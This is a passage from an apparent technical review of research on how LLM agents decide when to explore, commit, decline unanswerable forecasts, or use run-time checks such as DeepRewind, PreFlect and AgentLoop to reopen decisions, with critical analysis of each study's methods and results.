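*Look Before You Leap* also tested the agents in three altered versions of the household environment, with 274 tasks in each. One moved objects, for example from a kitchen counter to a bedroom drawer. Another changed what an action required, so that the agent might have to open a container that used to be open. The third added distractors, such as extra books when the task was to fetch a particular one.

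The task-only agent's success fell substantially. The agent with mixed training and an exploration phase had the highest success rate and the smallest drop. All the changes were in place before the agent arrived, so it could find them while exploring. The test doesn't show what the agent would do if somebody moved the book after it had made its plan.

An untrained Qwen3-4B succeeded less often with notes from a ten-step exploration phase than with no exploration, even when the explorer had been trained to explore. An ideal reasoner can't expect to do worse by receiving free information, because it can ignore whatever doesn't help, but a language model may treat incomplete notes as a full description.

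### Learning to search from a stronger model

Guan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Clearing the Fog*, found a related problem in the demonstrations that researchers use to train agents. In a simulated online shop, a typical human demonstration contained the steps that led to the right product but left out the searching. Only about 0.1% of the demonstrated actions were moves to the next page, back or to the home page, and an agent trained to imitate the demonstrations never made these moves. Reinforcement learning can't strengthen a useful action that an agent never tries, and in three agents that also had reinforcement learning, these moves made up at most about 1% of actions.

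Their method, SAFARI, starts with demonstrations from GPT-4o that include wrong turns. GPT-4o keeps its history as a tree. When a branch fails, it marks the branch as a dead end, returns to an earlier point and starts another. It can also mark an acceptable product as a backup while it looks for a better one. GPT-4o attempts each task five times. The researchers choose the attempt with the highest reward after a small penalty for each step, and keep it only if it fully succeeded. They then train a smaller model to imitate the attempts they kept.

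The student next learns when exploring is worthwhile. Partway through a task, the researchers compare GPT-4o's next action with the student's own. They finish the task five times after each action and train the student to prefer the action with the higher average reward. Suppose the student has found suitable shoes for $110 when the limit is $100. If buying them earns a reward of 0.7 and opening the next page leads to an average of 0.9, the researchers train it to prefer opening the next page. If further pages rarely contain anything better, they train it to prefer buying.

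However, the model that finishes these runs has learned never to go back, so the averages may undervalue an exploratory action whose benefit depends on changing course again later.

The table shows average rewards, where 1 is the best possible. The student here is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Agent | Online shop | Database queries | Science tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method, same student | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
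| SAFARI student | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o with a tree history | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The student depends heavily on its teacher. When it learned from the older demonstrations instead of GPT-4o's, its score in the shop fell from 0.72 to 0.66. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the teacher's knowledge may limit how the student explores, and that their agents still can't learn efficient exploration from scratch.

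They also report that exploration helps most on hard tasks. In the shop, SAFARI raised the average reward from 0.23 to 0.45 on hard tasks and lowered it from 1.00 to 0.89 on easy ones. But they sorted the tasks by the earlier method's scores and called a task easy if that method had scored a perfect 1, so any agent that made different mistakes would look worse on the easy tasks and better on the hard ones. Over all 198 tasks, the reward rose only from 0.70 to 0.72. Run length is better evidence that SAFARI adapts, because it rose from 5.0 steps on easy tasks to 6.2 on hard ones, while the earlier method took about four steps on both.

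One of the paper's examples also shows why a correct answer isn't proof of good exploration. Agents were asked how many official languages are spoken in Afghanistan. Earlier agents guessed the country's code and the label for an official language, and their query returned 0. The SAFARI agent first inspected the table of countries, and its query returned the right answer, 2. But that query counted the distinct values in the column that records whether a language is official. If the column contains only "yes" and "no", the query would return 2 for any country with both official and unofficial languages.

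### Questions that no evidence can settle

Sometimes the agent should neither answer nor investigate further. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) tested 12 models on questions such as whether a company's share price would be higher in ten trading days. A model could give a probability, search the web or decline. The search tool returned nothing from the future, so Aggarwal counted declining as the right choice and any probability as a commitment. Giving a probability is a narrower kind of commitment than adopting a plan, and it isn't premature in the usual sense, because waiting for more information would not have helped.

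The models saw different amounts of evidence across 40 cases:

| What the model saw | Gave a probability |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 6.5% |
| The current price and an earlier one | 14.8% |
| A full panel of market indicators | 54.0% |
| A full panel for a different asset | 3.5% |

In the wrong-entity control (last row), Aggarwal gave the panel matching dates so that the models could not reject it for being old. The drop to 3.5% shows that the models at least check whether the evidence is about the right entity, and that a professional-looking display isn't enough by itself.

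A model might still reject the wrong panel because it looks like a mistake, not because it recognises that the question is unanswerable. Aggarwal therefore ran another experiment using numbers for the right asset that were false because they came from an earlier date. Models gave a probability in 36.8% of cases when every number was false and 37.6% when every number was true. He concludes that the models respond to how authoritative the evidence looks rather than what it contains. This conclusion is too strong, because the models could not detect the false numbers. A model that read the indicators carefully and wrongly believed they could predict prices would also respond similarly to true and false numbers.

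The 54.0% figure also makes the problem look worse than it is, because it counts even a forecast of 52% as a commitment. Only 7.5% of responses to the full panel gave a probability at least 15 points away from 50%. The forecasts were still slightly less accurate than always answering 50%, with an average squared error of 0.281 compared with 0.250.

The models could usually tell that these questions were unanswerable. When Aggarwal told them to judge whether a question could be answered before acting, they called the questions unpredictable 90% of the time with the full panel, and the share that gave a probability fell from 54.0% to 10.2%. An equally long instruction to be thorough reduced that share only to 47.6%.

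Agents also fail to act on their own judgement when they search too long. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) studied agents that kept querying a failing source after judging its results useless. When their budget was doubled from 8 actions to 16, they answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth and succeeded no more often. Even a running count of useless results in their context didn't make them stop. Some agents therefore need help applying what they already know about the evidence. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) gives agents an explicit estimate of their uncertainty and reports better tradeoffs between performance and the resources used for exploring.

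### Training a model to decline

Aggarwal next trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. Half the unanswerable cases included a detailed but useless panel, and he paired these with cases in which the panel settled the question. As with CaRT's pairs, the model had to judge whether the evidence was sufficient, because the presence of a panel didn't indicate whether the question was answerable.

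On the original 40 cases, the main trained model never gave a probability, whichever panel it saw. With only 40 cases, its true rate of giving one could still be as high as about 9%. It also answered every question when the panel contained enough information to settle it. The 54.0% came from the 12 larger models, so it isn't the trained model's rate before training.

Aggarwal tested whether the model had simply learned to decline questions about the future. Some questions were about the future but could be answered by calculation, such as whether an alarm set for 25 minutes' time would ring before the hour. Others were about the present but unanswerable, such as whether a die already rolled and covered showed at least 6. The model declined all of the unanswerable questions and none of the answerable ones.

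The training has two weaknesses. When the model saw only two prices, it no longer guessed, but on 27 of the 40 questions it searched the web for information that didn't exist yet instead of declining to answer. Its behaviour also depended on the response format. When the format left no room for reasoning, the trained versions' accuracy on answerable questions fell from 89–99% to 46–78%. One version, trained on slightly fewer cases, gave a probability for all 48 unanswerable questions about cryptocurrencies and weather.

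### Whether any method teaches re-entry

Each method trains a different decision:

| Method | What the agent learns | When the lesson applies |
|---|---|---|
| CaRT | When to stop gathering information | Before an answer that ends the task |
| Exploration rewards | How to explore | Mainly before the task |
| SAFARI | How to explore, and when to explore instead of acting | Until a final action, such as a purchase |
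| Aggarwal's training | When to decline | At a single decision |

CaRT and Aggarwal's training can't teach agents to return to gathering information as they stand, because the task ends when the agent answers. The other two methods come closer. In failed runs without an exploration phase, agents with mixed training in *Look Before You Leap* recovered from errors 20.1% of the time, compared with 0.0% for task-only agents. They also spent 7.5% of their actions seeking information, compared with 1.0%. One task-only agent spent its last five steps trying to cool a mug with a fridge it wasn't standing next to, and got the response "Nothing happens" each time. But the two groups failed on different tasks, and an action that visibly does nothing is an easy cue to notice.

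SAFARI agents can abandon an assumption. In one science task, an agent had to freeze orange juice and assumed it would have to make the juice from an orange. It searched a drawer, a cupboard and a workshop for a juicing tool. It then noted that the kitchen might contain ready-made juice, and returned there to check the appliances it had skipped. The agent went back to gathering information only after its plan had repeatedly failed. SAFARI doesn't train agents on cases where facts change while a plan still seems to be working.

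The Estimate-Verify-Update method from Wang and colleagues, who studied belief inertia, could also help an agent recognise that its plan has failed, but only after the agent has observed something that contradicts the plan.

Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, trained the decision most directly. Their controller, SURE-Act, chooses what kind of action an agent takes next: asking the user, searching, making a reversible change or making an irreversible one. To create the training data, they stopped runs at 1,036 points, copied the environment and tried every kind of action available at each point. They then let the agent finish and scored the result:

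value = success − λ × interaction cost − η × serious error

λ and η weight the penalties for cost and unauthorised irreversible actions. The controller can learn from these scores that searching is better than another edit, even after execution has begun. With Qwen3-4B as the agent, the controller raised the overall score on a tool-use benchmark by up to 0.0575.

The controller also has a rule that prevents some late returns to gathering information. If it proposes the same kind of action three times in a row, it switches off for the rest of the run. The researchers added this rule because their training data measured the effect of only one intervention at a time, and the rule improved results. But if an import agent made one parser edit after another, the controller would switch off at the third edit, long before the failed import revealed a problem.

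Training for related decisions is also rare in systems where one model directs several others. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found no method in its collection that directly trained the directing model to decide when to stop.

Researchers could adapt CaRT's pairs to teach agents when to return to gathering information. They could make two copies of an import run in which the agent has already edited the parser several times, then add a refused login to one and a routine network timeout to the other. From each copy, they could try both continuing to edit and investigating first, and label the choice that led to the better result. The agent would then learn to investigate the refused login and keep working after the timeout. If it trained only on refused logins, it might learn to stop at every error.

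## Trials of run-time checks that reopen a decision

A developer who can't retrain a model can still change the loop it runs in. A run-time check is code added to that loop to detect a trigger while the agent works. When the trigger appears, the code makes the agent hold back, think again, fetch more evidence or undo part of its work.

### Tracing what rests on a mistake

Once the import agent learns that the credential has expired, it has to decide which of its thirty actions to undo. If it works backwards one step at a time, it reopens its latest edit first and the file-format theory last. In 1977, Richard Stallman and Gerald Sussman published a better method, *dependency-directed backtracking*, for a program that analysed electronic circuits. The method returns directly to the assumptions behind a contradiction and skips unrelated later choices.

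Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system of 1979 stores a justification with every belief. *PACMI* (2026) explains that when a justification fails, the system relabels the beliefs that relied on it. Suppose the import agent believes that the format changed and infers from this that the date column moved. If it retracts the first belief, it also retracts the second, unless the supplier's documentation independently confirms that the column moved. The survey *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) reports that Johan de Kleer's 1986 version could reason in several contexts at once, so a program could keep rival theories at the same time.

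Retracting beliefs is fast once the links between them are recorded. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) follows these links without calling a language model, in time proportional to the number of statements and links. Language models are bad at retraction. In *NAQD Env* (2026), three models had to withdraw work that depended on a fault and keep the rest. They withdrew at most 6% of what they should have, and only one of 3,150 attempts matched the correct answer.

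Recording the links is harder. *PACMI* takes them from annotations, which an agent doesn't have at run time. *TRACE* (2026) uses a model to propose earlier statements that new evidence might invalidate, then a verifier to examine each one, but this method may miss some hidden dependencies.

### How DeepRewind blocks a commitment

In *DEEPREWIND*, Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026) added truth maintenance to a deep-research agent, which searches the web over many steps and writes a report. They also added a gate meant to stop risky commitments before the agent makes them.

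DeepRewind keeps a graph of the agent's sources, evidence, claims, hypotheses, assumptions, commitments, plan steps and draft passages, with links that record which items support, contradict or depend on others. In one example, the agent asks whether renewables with storage or a mix that includes nuclear power would better supply a carbon-neutral grid. It gives the renewables hypothesis 62% and the mix 38%, and has already drafted a passage favouring renewables.

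Before the agent accepts a conclusion, GPT-4o predicts how the graph would change. DeepRewind then scores how hard the commitment would be to reverse, using three numbers between 0 and 1:

- *Narrowing* (κ) is the fall in uncertainty about the hypotheses. It equals (*H* before − *H* after)/log *K*, where *K* is the number of hypotheses and *H* = −Σ *p* log *p* is the entropy of their probabilities.
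- *Information loss* (λ) is the share of the evidence that contradicts the claim, weighted by strength and by how reliable its source is.
- *Recovery cost* (γ) is 3*d*/20, capped at 1, where *d* is the number of later items that would depend on the commitment.

The model also estimates *coverage*, the chance that the agent's future steps would expose a contradiction. The agent may commit if

(κ + λ + γ)/3 × (1 − coverage) ≤ 0.35

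A separate rule always blocks contested claims, which have substantial evidence on both sides and a belief between 40% and 60%.

Suppose the import agent used this gate after reading its two logs, with 80% on a changed format and 20% on a credential problem. If committing would move these probabilities to 98% and 2%, κ is 0.58. The agent has read no evidence against the format theory, so λ is 0. Five planned steps would depend on it, so γ is 0.75. The average is 0.44. With coverage at 0.5, the default when the model gives no estimate, the product is 0.22 and the gate allows the commitment. If the model instead sets coverage at 0.1, because editing a parser is unlikely to reveal a login problem, the product is 0.40 and the gate blocks the commitment.

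Coverage therefore determines the outcome in the most important cases. If nothing the agent has read contradicts a claim, as happens when it has looked at only one side of a question, the average can't exceed 2/3, and at the default coverage the product can't exceed 0.33. The gate then lets the claim through, however many steps depend on it.

### How it undoes one

DeepRewind gives each accepted commitment a trigger for retracting it. The trigger fires when new contradicting evidence has a reliability of at least 0.75 and a strength of at least 0.6, and belief in the claim has fallen below 50%. DeepRewind then removes the commitment and any justification that served only that commitment, marks dependent drafts and plans as stale, and keeps findings that have other support. In the energy example, it would retract the conclusion and mark the drafted passage as stale, but keep the sources and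 both hypotheses. The code does this without another call to a model.

The trigger can respond slowly. DeepRewind adds up the weight of the evidence for a claim, subtracts the weight against it, and converts the result to a probability. Suppose two parser logs each have a strength of 0.8 and a reliability of 0.9, which together add 1.44 in favour of the format theory. A refused login with a strength of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.95 subtracts 0.86. If the agent started at even odds, its belief in the format theory is still 64%, and the trigger does not fire until a second refusal arrives. The sum counts the two logs as separate support even though an expired login would explain both.

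### What DeepRewind achieved

Abaskohi and colleagues tested four models on two benchmarks of 100 research tasks each. Recall, the share of reference findings that appear in the agent's report, rose by 3.6 percentage points on average, and precision rose by 3.1. With GPT-5.4, recall on one benchmark went from 36.5% to 40.3%. The run took 14% longer and used 6.5% more input tokens and 4.2% more output tokens.

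They also report 59.1% fewer premature commitments. This figure comes only from GPT-4o and averages three starting conditions:

| The claim the agent starts from | Standard agent | With DeepRewind |
|---|---|---|
| A single proposed answer (the ordinary setup) | 31.7% | 13.1% |
| The most plausible of five | 24.0% | 8.5% |
| The least plausible of five | 46.4% | 20.2% |
| Average | 34.0% | 13.9% |

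The percentages are the share of accepted commitments that later evidence in the same run invalidated, so they depend on what the agent finds after committing. An agent that stops searching as soon as it commits would score a perfect 0%, and a false claim that later evidence doesn't refute isn't counted. The measure also counts a claim as premature if it was reasonable to accept on the evidence available but later proved wrong, which is the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey described.

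A gate can also lower the figure just by delaying commitments. Suppose each later search has a 5% chance of exposing a false claim. If the agent accepts the claim with eight searches left, it has a 34% chance of being counted as premature. With two searches left, the chance falls to 10%, even though the claim is the same. The recall results are stronger evidence that DeepRewind helps, because recall is measured by comparing the final report with a fixed list of findings.

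Testing the parts separately shows that most of the benefit came from the gate:

| Version (GPT-4o) | Recall, first benchmark | Premature commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | 16.2% | 31.7% |
| Graph and predictions, with no effect on decisions | 16.5% | 30.9% |
| Rollback without the gate | 17.8% | 31.2% |
| Gate without rollback | 19.0% | 14.5% |
| Both | 19.6% | 13.1% |

Rollback alone could hardly change the last column, which counts refuted commitments even if the agent later repairs them. Rollback alone raised recall by 1.6 points, though, so repairing mistakes was useful.

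In another test, the researchers planted evidence before the agent began. When this evidence went against the starting claim, the standard agent avoided adopting the planted position without independent support in 38% of runs, compared with 76% for DeepRewind. The researchers also describe a test in which strong evidence for a rival claim arrives right after the first commitment. This would be the most direct test of re-entry, but the paper gives no results for it.

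Nobody has checked whether the predictions behind the gate are accurate, because the benchmarks have no correct values to compare them with. The paper doesn't report how many commitments the gate blocked, so the gain could come from good estimates of reversibility or simply from making the agent commit less often. Abaskohi and colleagues also chose the best of a few settings they tried, which may overstate the gain.

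### Criticising a plan before carrying it out

DeepRewind examines conclusions one at a time, whereas *PreFlect* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examines the whole plan before the agent's first action, when changing it wastes no work. Wang, Cao and colleagues compared successful and failed runs on other tasks and identified three common planning errors: not checking every condition in the question, choosing an unsuitable tool, and reading sources superficially. The agent checks each new plan for these errors and revises it if it finds any. It can also make a new plan when it judges that progress has stalled, and the code forces a new plan at steps 6 and 12 if the agent hasn't made one recently.

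On GAIA, a set of 165 practical research questions, GPT-4.1 solved 46.1% with the basic agent and 58.2% with PreFlect. The total cost rose by 17.6%, from $46.31 to $54.48. The agent solved 50.3% without the list of planning errors and 51.5% without replanning during the run, so it needed both for most of the gain. Because the code also forces replanning on a schedule, these results don't show how well the agent recognises a stall.

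One recorded run suggests that the method can be slow. The agent had to find the meaning of a symbol on a website that no longer existed, and it spent the first 14 of its 20 steps on dead links and irrelevant results. Under the replanning schedule, it must have revised its plan at least twice by then. At step 15, it decided to retrieve an archived image of the site. The check showed that the agent's tools couldn't fetch images from web pages, so the agent read the archived page's text instead and found the answer.

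PreFlect flagged 74% of plans as risky. Some of those plans would probably have worked, since the basic agent solved 46% of the same questions without any check. The paper doesn't measure how many, but the overall gain means the revisions did more good than harm.

### Giving the model explicit probabilities

*Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) tracks beliefs in a separate program instead of in the language model. The program keeps a probability for every possible hidden state and updates it by Bayes' rule after each observation. The model receives these probabilities, but not the history behind them, and chooses the next action.

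They tested this on a standard puzzle in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door earns 10, opening the other loses 100, and listening again costs 1. Each sound points to the right door 85% of the time. Opening a door after one sound loses 6.5 on average, while opening it after two matching sounds gains 6.7, because the agent's confidence is then 97%. GPT-4o played 40 rounds with each method:

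| What GPT-4o sees | Chose the safe door | Extra listens per round | Tokens per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the latest sound | 80% | 0 | 459 |
| Its own written summary of its beliefs | 80% | 0 | 249 |
| Calculated probabilities | 95% | 1.45 | 1,270 |

The written summary did not change what the model did, but the calculated probabilities made it gather more information. However, when the researchers reran the same setup for a separate comparison, the model chose the safe door in only 21 of 25 rounds (84%). The abstract lists six competing methods, but Chattopadhayay and Halder ran only the two in the table, so nobody knows whether an ordinary *ReAct* agent would have listened again.

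One variant led to the opposite error. When the program stopped taking the sounds into account, the probabilities stayed at 50%, and in 23 of 25 rounds the agent was still listening when it ran out of turns. On a larger task with 64 possible states, the method showed no clear gain in reward.

The program also needs a complete list of the possible states and the probability of each observation in each state, so it can't account for an expired credential if nobody listed that state.

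### Acting on repeated states

*Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a much simpler trigger. Its agent runs on Jev, a fast model that scores a list of permitted actions without writing any reasoning. The code counts how often Jev has taken each action in each observed state. When Jev proposes the same action in the same state for the third time, the code discards the proposal, and a large language model chooses the next two actions before Jev takes over again.

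In one household task, Jev had to put a cooled tomato in a microwave. It put the tomato in without cooling it, then kept opening, closing and examining the microwave. When Jev tried to examine the microwave a third time, the language model intervened, opened the door and took the tomato out. Jev then finished the task, whereas without the language model it had run out of its 100 steps.

These are the success rates on three sets of text-based tasks:

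| Controller | Household | Map reading | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 78% | 39% | 54% |
| Jev, with its next-best action in place of a repeated one | 89% | 62% | 66% |
| Jev, with GPT-6 Astra stepping in after repeats | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra throughout | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Preventing repetition helped, but choosing a better action mattered more. On the map task, forcing Jev to take its next-best action cut excess repeats from 5,462 to 42, but Jev still failed 38% of the tasks. With help from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it made 282 excess repeats and failed 3%.

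The timing of the help probably mattered too. When the researchers called in a language model at random for about as many actions, success was 74% on the map task, compared with 99% when repetition triggered the help. Part of this difference may arise because the random version handed back control after each action, while the triggered version allowed two in a row.

Repetition was a fairly accurate sign here that a run would fail. When Jev worked alone, it repeated itself in 159 runs and succeeded in only 24 of them (15%). But a check for repetition misses single mistakes that can't be undone. All 17 of the cooking tasks that Jev failed with GPT-6 Astra's help ended when Jev did something irreversible, such as destroying an ingredient. The check would also miss the import agent, whose thirty edits to the parser are all different.

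### Judging whether another call will add anything

*AgentLoop* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) mainly guards against acting too late, whereas the checks above mostly guard against acting too soon. After each round, a verifier model takes the request, the draft answer and a summary of the evidence, and outputs whether the answer is complete, what is missing, and whether getting it requires another tool call. If evidence is missing, the agent makes another call. If the evidence is there but the draft doesn't use it, the agent rewrites the answer. If the answer is complete, the agent can stop.

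AgentLoop also compares the last two rounds. If the agent used the same tools with similar inputs and got similar results, another round will probably add little. This comparison is a rough substitute for the value of information, and Zheng and colleagues say their marker for low-value work isn't a strict estimate of information gain. It measures whether recent calls found anything new, which can differ from what the next call would find. Ten similar parser logs suggest that an eleventh would be useless, but a login test could still find something new. The check would catch the untested login only if the verifier listed it as missing evidence.

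The method used up to 88% fewer tokens than the alternative that used the most, and verification took at most 3.6% of the running time. On one set of tasks, removing the checks raised the average number of rounds from 3.4 to 7.4 and lowered accuracy from 94% to 61%. That comparison also removed the step that rewrites incomplete answers, so the differences can't be attributed to the stopping rule alone. On 96 hand-labelled requests, chosen to include many hard ones, the verifier had a precision of 84% and a recall of 91%.

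### How the triggers compare

The trials used different tasks and models, so the costs below don't form a ranking:

| Check | Trigger | Response | Measured cost | Missed and false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRewind, gate | A commitment looks hard to reverse | Hold the claim back | 14% more time, including rollback | At default coverage, misses claims that nothing yet contradicts; false alarms not reported |
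| DeepRewind, rollback | Reliable evidence outweighs a claim's support | Retract the claim and what depends on it | No extra model call | Misses dependencies that aren't in the graph |
| PreFlect | A plan matches a known error, or progress stalls | Revise the plan | 17.6% more money | Flagged 74% of plans; noticed one stall only at step 15 |
| Belief-State Engine | Probabilities leave too much doubt | The model can choose to observe again | 2.8 times the tokens of the simplest agent | Misses any state that isn't on its list |
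| Loop-triggered routing | The same action comes up a third time in the same state | A language model takes two actions | On average 31% to 71% cheaper than a language model throughout | 15% of Jev's looping runs succeeded anyway; misses irreversible mistakes |
| AgentLoop | Evidence is missing, or recent rounds look alike | Call a tool, write the answer or stop | At most 3.6% of running time | 84% precision and 91% recall on mostly hard cases |

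All these triggers use text or probabilities that the operator can inspect, whereas monitoring a model's hidden states requires access to its internals.

### Thinking again and looking again

A check can send the agent to get new evidence or only make it reconsider the evidence it has. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems to study what usually happens after an agent suspects a problem. They did not check the annotations against a second reading by people. In 68 of the runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and agents acted on it in seven of those.

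In 34 runs, the agents responded to a suspected problem, usually by retrying or making a new plan. Four of these responses removed part of the error, and none removed all of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief, so the agent ended up in a different form of the same loop. The sample contains only failures, so it leaves out runs that succeeded because of replanning. It still shows how replanning can fail when the agent never states which belief it needs to revise.

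Wang and colleagues judged that restoring an earlier state would have been enough to solve the problem in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have repeated the mistake.

Some of these agents could have recovered without a new observation, because the contradicting evidence was often already in the record. They needed a check that compared a specific belief with specific evidence, much as the Estimate-Verify-Update method does for an agent's latest action. Wang and colleagues judged that an independent reader of the unused evidence could have caught 74% of the failures, and that testing beliefs against the environment could have caught 43%. They based these judgements on recorded runs, and nobody reran the agents with the checks in place.

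The import agent, by contrast, has to test the login, because the login appears in neither of its logs. In *Omni-Decision* (2026), an unresolved contradiction between observations stays on a list and blocks the final answer until new evidence settles it, so the agent can't dismiss the conflict by thinking about it for longer. A similar rule could make an agent check any untested assumption that a long repair depends on.

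Extra knowledge can sometimes replace a new observation. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) argues that advice helps only if it comes from a stronger model than the one doing the work. PreFlect's results suggest that this requirement is too strict, since its agents improved with the same underlying model. But they also had lessons from other runs in the list of planning errors, and without that list the gain on GAIA fell from 12.1 points to 4.2.

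### When checking does more harm than good

Checks can also waste effort or make an agent drop a good plan, as happened with the cautious agents in Tileworld when planning took time. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) measures the effect of an intervention by running each task with and without it. A *recovery* is a failure that the intervention turns into a success, and a *disruption* is a success that it turns into a failure. One comparison had 7 recoveries and 11 disruptions, so the intervention caused four more failures than it prevented.

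Whether a check helps overall depends on how often the agent would have failed without it. Suppose a check turns 20% of failures into successes but also turns 10% of successes into failures. An agent that fails half its tasks gains 5 percentage points, but one that fails only 10% loses 7. The break-even failure rate is 33%. The study found the same pattern, with the harm concentrated where agents already succeeded often. Preventing the check from firing in the first few steps recovered 2 to 3 points.

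A strong model doing routine work should therefore face fewer interruptions than a weak model doing hard work. But a strong model can still benefit from interruptions. DeepRewind raised GPT-5.4's recall by 3.8 points on both benchmarks, slightly more than it raised GPT-4o's, probably because GPT-5.4 still missed most of the reference findings.

Yu and colleagues varied how soon their check fired, using 60 extra tasks. The table shows the results with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the helper:

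| Earlier repeats needed before help | Tasks solved | Calls to the language model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 1,006 |
| 2 | 53 | 833 |
| 3 | 47 | 975 |

Stepping in earlier used 21% more calls and solved no more tasks. Waiting longer solved fewer tasks and also used more calls, perhaps because Jev was harder to correct by then. On the household tasks, asking for help whenever Jev reported low confidence raised the number of calls from 230 to 399, and the agent still solved 127 of 134 tasks.
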